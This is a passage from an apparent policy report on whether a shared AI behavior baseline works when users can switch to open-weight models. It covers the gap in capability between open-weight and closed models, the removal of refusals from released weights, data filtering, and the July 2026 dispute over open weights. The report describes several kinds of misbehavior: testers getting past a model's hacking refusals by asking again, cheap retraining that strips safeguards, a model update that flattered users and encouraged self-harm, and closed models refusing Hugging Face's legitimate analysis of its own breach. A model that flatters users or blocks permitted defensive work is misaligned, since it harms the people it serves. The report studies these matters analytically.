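Buyers and sellers of illegal drugs seem harder to discourage. In November 2014 police in several countries shut down a number of hidden online drug markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), found that the shutdowns had a limited, short-lived effect, and that prices on the remaining markets didn't rise even though many dealers retired.

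These studies fit the guess that casual users rarely switch and determined ones usually do, but we can't use them to estimate displacement for AI. It could be higher, because a person can change chatbots alone, while moving a community requires persuading other people to come along.

Models that will help with dangerous tasks are available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again a few times.

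Price won't deter people either. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### When the outside model is weaker

The formula assumes that the outside model helps a displaced user as much as a member's model would have. If the outside model is weaker, the harm prevented is *m* × *q* × (1 − *d* × *c*), where *c* is the harm a displaced user can do with the outside model as a fraction of the harm they could have done with the member's model. With the invented figures for determined users, the baseline prevents 4 percent of the harm if the outside model is equally useful (*c* = 1), 38 percent if it is half as useful (*c* = 0.5), and 72 percent if it is useless (*c* = 0).

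A joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives an idea of how much *c* can vary. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the targeted program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

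The gap was narrower in a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the top two finished in six and seven of ten attempts. If finished attacks were a fair measure of harm, *c* would be about 0.15, and the baseline in the example would prevent about 62 percent of the harm. This estimate is crude, and the simulation had no active defenders, but it shows how much of a refusal's value can depend on the gap in ability between models.

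Open-weight models keep improving, so they eventually match any particular ability of the members' models. Members' refusals can therefore delay a determined attacker even where they can't stop one. The delay lasts until a capable model without the rules becomes available, whether its weights are open or closed. If a holdout sells a closed model only a month behind the members' best and lets it help with hacking, the members' refusals delay attackers by one month.

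### How far behind open-weight models are

Most published estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many general benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

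*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January on the research group Epoch AI's own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar result from the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in the spring.

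| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | general benchmarks | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | general benchmarks | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

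The lag has shrunk over the longer term, though not steadily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average had fallen to around three months by October 2025, so the four months that Edwards and Emberson found was a slight increase. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025.

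### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from when each count stops. AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release, while Lee and Barry count up to October. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. If the weights came out on schedule, the model was about five months behind at release, well within AISI's range.

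The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on 70 short hacking tasks but by almost seven on long simulated attacks, although it considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can train a model on public test questions, by accident or on purpose.

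Open-weight models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 was weaker in cybersecurity, although Raschka puts it only 95 days behind on general benchmarks at its release. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If so, when members' models refuse to write attacks, they may also limit the hacking ability of models distilled from them by giving those models fewer examples to learn from, though this is still speculation.

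A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses and no planned way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. After a jump like that, a model that is a few months behind can fail at the task altogether.

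These figures only approximate what organizers of a baseline would want to know. They compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, but the laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private. Both cybersecurity estimates also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so a criminal who wants to run one privately may have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

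### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI sees the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Hirshleifer's best-shot rule is more encouraging here, since one developer with an excellent model can help protect software that everybody uses.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. This was one company's decision about access, so it's only an analogy for a shared rule. The browser maker Mozilla used the head start to fix security bugs in Firefox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that developers fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It credits 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview. More than 100 people contributed code.

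Few software projects have a hundred people to spare for fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. The security company VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found that, five months after the project began, only 202 findings, or 0.8 percent, had a confirmed fix, and fewer than one in ten had been reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may be minor or mistaken, but GLM-5.3 arrived after about five months, so much of the preparation time passed before the work was done.

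Publishing a fix can also create a temporary danger, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need time to distribute a fix as well as to write it.

Events since GLM-5.3's release can be read in different ways. Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, had argued in early autumn in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, that little had changed more than a month after its release, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his argument, but he is nervous about it and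 no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He expects an expensive period of adjustment rather than a collapse.

GLM-5.3 may not quite match Mythos. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scores 165, although some scores rest on only a few tests. A rise in disclosed flaws partly reflects defenders finding them, so it isn't simply a count of harm.

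A delay of a few months helps much less in biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* summarizes Dario Amodei's argument that a capable enough model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defenses would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay still postpones the attack, and it might allow some stockpiling or better screening of synthetic DNA orders. But it won't produce the equivalent of Mozilla's 423 repairs. A baseline that leaves out one capable developer therefore protects much less against biological weapons, which makes the case for bringing in that developer much stronger.

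### Whether a leaky baseline is worth having

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones on the newest abilities, but some open-weight model can probably now do anything that a closed model could do last winter. Some people think that restraint by the leading developers is already pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) wrote in June that freely available models had closed the gap, and he agreed with Western intelligence agencies that offensive hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. His claim was premature for the newest abilities, since Kimi K3 failed at all 41 takeovers a month later, but it has held up better as a claim about which abilities eventually become freely available.

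How much of a harm the baseline prevents depends on how much of that harm casual users cause. The usual reply, that most people never switch models, seems right for these users, who use whatever came with their phone or their job and usually give up after a refusal. If casual users account for 90 percent of a certain harm and determined ones for 10 percent, the baseline in the example prevents about 59 percent of it. If the proportions are reversed, it prevents about 10 percent. Ordinary bad advice is like the first case, while biological weapons are like the second and perhaps more extreme, since one determined person could do more damage than millions of careless ones.

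The objection is therefore strong against a baseline presented as a way to stop terrorists, but weak against one presented as a way to improve conduct toward ordinary users. Organizers could reasonably include both kinds of rules, but they would be unwise to justify the whole baseline as a way to stop terrorism, which is the harm it is least able to prevent.

Ordinary users may also leave for reasons unrelated to the rules. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses are moving to open-weight models because leading closed ones cost too much. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. One investor predicted open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business queries. If members kept only the remaining 5 percent, the baseline would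 prevent about 4 percent of casual harm in that market, hardly more than it prevents among determined users now. The loss would be smaller if some of those open-weight models came from members and kept their rules after release.

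## What happens to the rules when weights are released

Whether a member's open-weight model keeps following its rules after release depends on who runs it and how they have modified it. OpenAI, for example, took more care than most developers do when it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, delayed the release for extra safety tests and published the results. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since. No behavior baseline covered gpt-oss, but if OpenAI had promised under one that its models would refuse such requests, the models it released would have met that promise, and people could still have turned them into hundreds of versions that don't refuse.

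### From the developer to the user

People can reach the same open-weight model in several ways, and the member's promise covers only some of them.

| How people reach the model | Who controls its behavior | Whether the member's promise applies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | the developer | yes |
| The original weights, run by the user | the user, who starts with the developer's rules | only to the weights as released |
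| Another company's service | that company | only if that company has agreed to the rules too |
| A company's adaptation for its own purposes | the company that adapted it | no, though many of the rules may survive |
| A version modified to remove the rules | whoever modified it or runs it | no |

A user who downloads the original weights and changes nothing gets a model that still refuses what its developer trained it to refuse. But the developer can no longer correct that copy. It can only publish a corrected version, which users don't have to adopt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares gpt-oss with GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done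 the same with gpt-oss, whose larger model people download more than three million times a month.

When another company runs the original weights as an online service, it can supervise their use much as the developer of a closed model does. But the company chooses whether to do so, and it may never have signed on to the common baseline.

A company that adapts the model, say to answer questions about its insurance policies, may weaken the rules without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users damaged a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often missed the damage. The insurer would probably want to restore the model's refusals if it knew they were gone. Members could help by publishing a short set of checks for companies to rerun after adapting a model.

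Other people remove the rules on purpose, through further training that can remove learned refusals at low cost. Publishing filters along with the weights wouldn't stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can easily disable such filters.

Displacement wouldn't disappear even if every developer joined the baseline. A determined user refused by a closed model could turn to an altered copy of a member's open-weight model, as long as the copy was capable enough for the task. Recruiting the last holdout would therefore achieve less than one would expect from the seawall comparison, unless members also agreed on what they may release.

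### How common modified versions are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, gives the most recent count. It covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. 10a Labs searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, went through everything that 15 known producers had published, and used a language model to sort the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behavior, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Including merged models and harmful datasets, the total was 12,360 entries.

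People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, and about 338 a month after the work became easier to automate. Copies make the originals hard to withdraw. People repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, often under other accounts and sometimes on other sites, so removing the first upload leaves those copies in place.

Much of this material started with companies that belong to at least one of the four agreements. 10a Labs traced 57 percent of the modified models to Western developers. Among those whose original model it could identify, 52 percent were versions of Meta's Llama, 17 percent of Google's Gemma and 15 percent of Mistral AI's models. These three companies' models account for nearly half of everything 10a Labs counted. About another 30 percent came from the Qwen models of Alibaba, a Chinese company that appears on none of the agreements' published lists. The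 Western companies haven't broken a promise, since none of the four agreements forbids releasing weights and many of these models are older than the agreements. But the companies' membership doesn't prevent the rules from being removed from their models.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 modified models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2 percent. The two studies must define "modified" differently, because the earlier one found almost as many models a year sooner.

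Use is much harder to measure than supply. The models in the 2025 study had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14 percent of the total, and a typical model probably has far fewer downloads than the average. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because an automated system may fetch the same file many times and one file can serve thousands of people.

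10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model of this kind. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. 10a Labs judged 25 percent of the applications explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or hacking, and the rest ambiguous. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in total, or about seven each, so most of them probably have a small audience. At least one commercial service has a larger audience. The service commissioned its own modified model and sells access to it alongside mainstream models.

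These numbers don't measure harm. The clearest evidence of harm so far involves images rather than text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can't stop people from retraining its model, but it can try to release one that lacks the knowledge needed for dangerous tasks. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use that knowledge. Removing them is much less useful to an attacker if the model never learned the material.

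O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. A filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the training text. In a milder version, during the last phase of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and returned those that looked harmless. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

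Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On questions about the filtered subject, in the format that made guessing hardest, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else the researchers tested. The researchers tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps of this training. By contrast, outside testers have generally undone earlier defenses, which developers add to a finished model, within a few hundred steps. Further training with no harmful purpose also undid the best of these earlier defenses, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

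There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on filtering. A filtered model could still answer a question if given a document containing the answer, so web search might supply the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model. They also concede that 300 million tokens isn't much for a serious attacker, but they think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless research data they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Finally, they tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so it isn't known how well filtering would work on a model as capable as the best ones of late 2026.

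OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Halving the text on a subject is much weaker than removing it, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a better result. If so, a baseline that only required members to "filter dangerous data" would let a member comply with filtering too weak to have any effect.

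### A model with removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model for them and another for everyone else, but training a large model twice is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get several versions from a single training run.

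One method adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When a piece of training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time (half the time, in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. The developer can later switch the module off, or delete it before releasing the weights.

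The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. They measured how much of a subject was left by finding what fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to perform as well on that subject as the model being tested. A score of 1 means nothing is missing. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores well above 0, because general language skills help with any text. The modular model nearly matched the results of five separately filtered models with about a fifth as much training.

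The modular model did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject label, which is closer to real training data. On subjects that were supposed to be missing, the modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models scored 0.85. A filter can't catch a virology paper that nobody has labeled. In the modular model, the virology module seems to absorb much of what such papers teach because it already specializes in the subject. The researchers haven't confirmed this explanation.

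The method worked at every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more thorough as the models grew. But even the largest is far smaller than a leading model, and the researchers trained only one model of each type at the largest sizes. They don't know whether the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot would disturb the separation. They also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the researchers' claim of durability is weaker.

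A company that both sells closed models and releases weights would have an obvious commercial reason to do this, since it could offer the complete model to approved laboratories through its own service and publish the version without the virology module. Removing a module would work less well for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this much.

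### Honesty can't be filtered in

Filtering suits rules against things that require specific, rare knowledge, but many of the rules people want in a behavior baseline forbid things that don't. A chatbot needs no special knowledge to claim to be human, flatter its user or hide an advertisement in its advice. Any model that can write a convincing character in a story can do all of these, and a developer couldn't remove the ability without ruining the model for ordinary writing.

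The evidence so far fits this. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and the original researchers had found them easier to trick in some ways. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, a willingness to attempt harmful requests, or following a particular set of principles. This hypothesis is based on a few studies of fairly small models, but if it is right, no amount of filtering will make a released model keep to a baseline's principles after someone has trained it to ignore them.

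Rules about honesty and manners can survive in practice because most people have no reason to remove them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model gains nothing by making it lie about being a machine, but someone running a romance scam does, and will choose or make a version that lies. This differs from a user unlocking a model for private use, because the person who removes an honesty rule is often not the person it was supposed to protect. Once weights are released, a promise of honesty mainly protects people who run the model themselves or deal with an operator that wants it to be honest, and does little for the scammer's victims.

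### Testing the worst version before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to make the most dangerous version of it and see how much harm it could do. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss by removing its refusals and then training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

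OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below the High level of its Preparedness Framework, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It generally did a little better than the open-weight models. In separate biology tests that OpenAI ran with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and neither the altered gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little danger, and released them.

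The comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI also decided for itself how much danger was acceptable.

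Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running such tests before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

OpenAI's reasoning was about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), written by a group of experts from AI companies, universities and nonprofits, recommended this approach. It makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many releases, however, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability, and each new release may score up to 3 points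 higher. After ten releases the score could be 90, though no single release raised it by more than 3 points. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

A marginal-risk standard causes a further problem when not everyone has joined the baseline. If members may release anything no more dangerous than what is already available, the least careful holdout sets the limit for all of them. An absolute limit would prevent this, but members would then have to withhold models while a holdout gave away equally dangerous ones. Members might compromise by using marginal risk up to some level of danger and an absolute limit beyond it. The absolute limit would make sense mainly where members are still ahead of the holdouts, because withholding a model has an effect there.

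### The dispute of July 2026

Developers publicly disagree about how far these risks justify limiting the release of weights. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation.

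On July 24, dozens of companies including Nvidia and Meta responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and public institutions use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, keep a few companies from dominating the market, and give customers control over their own data. They accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They write that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

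An incident from the same month supports their point about defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze the records of the attack. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, and Hugging Face used open-weight models that it could run itself. A baseline could make this problem worse, because if every member adopted the same refusal, a defender turned away by one closed model would be turned away by all the others.

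Anthropic didn't sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its closed-model business. Dario Amodei replied on July 27, in a statement from Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

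He wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. He thinks they would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. He also mentions the modular training research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

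Amodei rejects two claims he finds in the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories wrote more cautiously about safety, saying that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to it. Still, they and Amodei seem to disagree about timing. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while he wants tests to come first. Waiting for harm is easier to defend for a closed model, which the developer can fix afterwards, than for weights that nobody can recall. But testing first could hold back a useful model because of a harm that would never have happened, and a badly designed test would do this often.

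Each side's position suits its business, as Axios points out. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, since it signed although most of its models are closed. These business interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but they don't show that either side is wrong. The most useful fact for the organizers of a baseline may be that neither side wants a ban or objects to testing as such.

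### What a baseline could ask of members that release weights

Organizers would first have to decide whether a promise covers a model only as released or also after outsiders have modified it. Suppose a developer promises that its models don't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Almost any developer can keep that promise for the weights as released. If the promise must still hold after a competent outsider has spent a month trying to change the weights, only a developer that has kept the knowledge out of its model has a chance of keeping it. No developer has a chance of keeping a promise that its model will stay honest after that much effort to change it. Organizers could reasonably ask for the stronger promise on biological weapons and the weaker one on everything else, as long as the text says so plainly.

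Only tests before release can show whether a member can keep the stronger promise. The baseline could require a worst-case study like OpenAI's, preferably by an outside group, with a published result. Such a study needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, which would burden smaller developers. Members could jointly pay for a testing laboratory and reserve it for themselves, making testing a club good rather than a burden. The tests would also need a common pass mark. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

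A baseline could also require staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards or plans while it still has control. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short staged release. The benefit is temporary because the developer eventually loses control, but defenders get some time to prepare. A long delay would put a member at a disadvantage, since the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months and a rival could take its place in that time. As another possible stage, the developer could keep part of the model on its server, though this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing part.

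License terms require almost nothing of a member, which is one reason not to expect much of them. Many licenses forbid harmful uses, but these terms are often dropped when others build on the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licenses from models to the applications built on them and found that restrictions on use survived in only 0.4 percent of cases. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Mistral, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent model families that have no such restrictions to begin with. Where the terms do exist, they can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models had served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license explicitly prohibited. A license won't influence an anonymous person who has already decided to remove a model's refusals, though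 it may still influence an established company that has lawyers and something to lose.

The simplest choice is to exempt all open-weight models. The EU Code has a partial version of this exemption, which excuses developers of freely licensed models from its documentation measures unless the model is among the most capable. A full exemption would make it easy for companies such as Meta and Mistral AI to join, and it would do little harm for small models. For the most capable models it would be a serious loophole, because a member could avoid any rule it disliked by publishing the weights. Exempting only models below a certain level of ability would avoid most of this problem. Both sides of the July dispute might also accept it, since Amodei spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models from testing.

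Any of these requirements except the full exemption would burden some members much more than others. A company that sells only closed models could vote for the strictest release rules and bear none of the burden, while Meta, Mistral AI or Nvidia would have to test, delay or withhold products that they now give away. If the companies that release weights think the baseline burdens them and benefits their closed rivals, they may well stay out, and the common rules would then not cover their models even on the day of release.

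## Whether holdouts gain or lose commercially

A holdout profits from a baseline if the members' rules push customers toward the holdout, and loses if customers, courts or governments punish it for lacking those rules. If holdouts profit, the baseline is less likely to last, because members will find it hard to keep turning away business that a competitor will take.

There is no full behavior baseline for companies to stay out of, so the evidence comes from companies in roughly similar positions. Meta refused the EU Code. Grok and Character.AI were unusually permissive products. The big Chinese open-weight developers aren't on any of the four agreements' lists. Anthropic kept limits that one of its largest potential customers wanted it to drop.

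### How staying out could pay or cost

A developer could gain from staying out in several ways:

- It saves the cost of compliance, such as monitoring, filters and outside tests.
- It answers requests that members refuse, and may win the customers who sent them.
- It can release a model sooner.
- It appeals to people who dislike limits on principle, including some who would rarely run into one.

It could also lose:

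- Business customers may avoid a supplier whose model could embarrass them or break the law.
- Governments may block the product or refuse to buy it.
- People whom the product harms may sue, and regulators may fine the company.
- Insurers may charge more or decline to cover it. None of the cases here includes a known insurance premium, so this cost is a guess.

How much a holdout saves on compliance depends on which rule it skips. A refusal costs almost nothing and is usually shorter than an answer. Monitoring, such as the system OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach, can cost much more. So a holdout that skips process rules such as monitoring mostly saves money, while one that skips behavior rules such as refusals mostly hopes to attract customers.

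Whether a holdout gains commercially depends on whom it sells to. Suppose, with invented figures, that looser behavior raises a developer's revenue from consumers by 10 percent and lowers its revenue from businesses by 15 percent. A developer that earns $60 million from consumers and $40 million from businesses breaks even, because it gains $6 million and loses $6 million. One that earns $20 million from consumers and $80 million from businesses gains $2 million and loses $12 million, so companies with different customers could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same rule.

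### Meta after refusing the EU Code

In July 2025, OpenAI said it would sign the EU Code, which it saw as a workable way to meet European rules and grow in the region (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). Meta refused a week later. It had already criticized the Commission's work on general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*), so the refusal can't have surprised investors much.

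Meta's overall results show no penalty for the refusal, but they wouldn't reveal a small one. Twelve days after the refusal, Meta reported quarterly revenue 22 percent higher than a year earlier, and its shares rose about 11 percent the next day. That quarter had ended before the refusal, however, and almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. The company was worth roughly $1.8 trillion, so an ordinary one-day move of 2 percent amounted to about $35 billion. Losing a European AI business worth a few billion dollars wouldn't have been visible in the share price.

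Limits on access are no easier to attribute to Meta's refusal. The license for its Llama 4 models, published three months earlier, already withheld rights from companies based in the EU. If a European firm couldn't use Llama 4 in the autumn of 2025, the cause was that earlier license.

Consumers don't seem to have held the refusal against Meta. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 Meta AI had 17.7 percent of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, just ahead of Google's Gemini at 17.2 percent. Microsoft had signed the Code, and its consumer Copilot app lost 84 percent of its daily American users between March and July. These figures are American and the Code is European, so they can't show how the refusal affected Meta in Europe. Meta can also promote its assistant to the billions of people who use its social networks. Apptopia puts the app's churn, the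 share of users who stop using it, at 53 percent, and estimates that users spend far less time on it than on rival apps.

There is no sign that refusing hurt Meta, but a modest loss would not show up in these figures. A year may also be too short to judge, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### Grok and the undressing scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X could give xAI's chatbot Grok a photo of a real person and get back an image of that person undressed. Some of the photos were of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU Code the summer before, so it wasn't a pure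 holdout, and the case is useful mainly as evidence of how permissive behavior affects sales.

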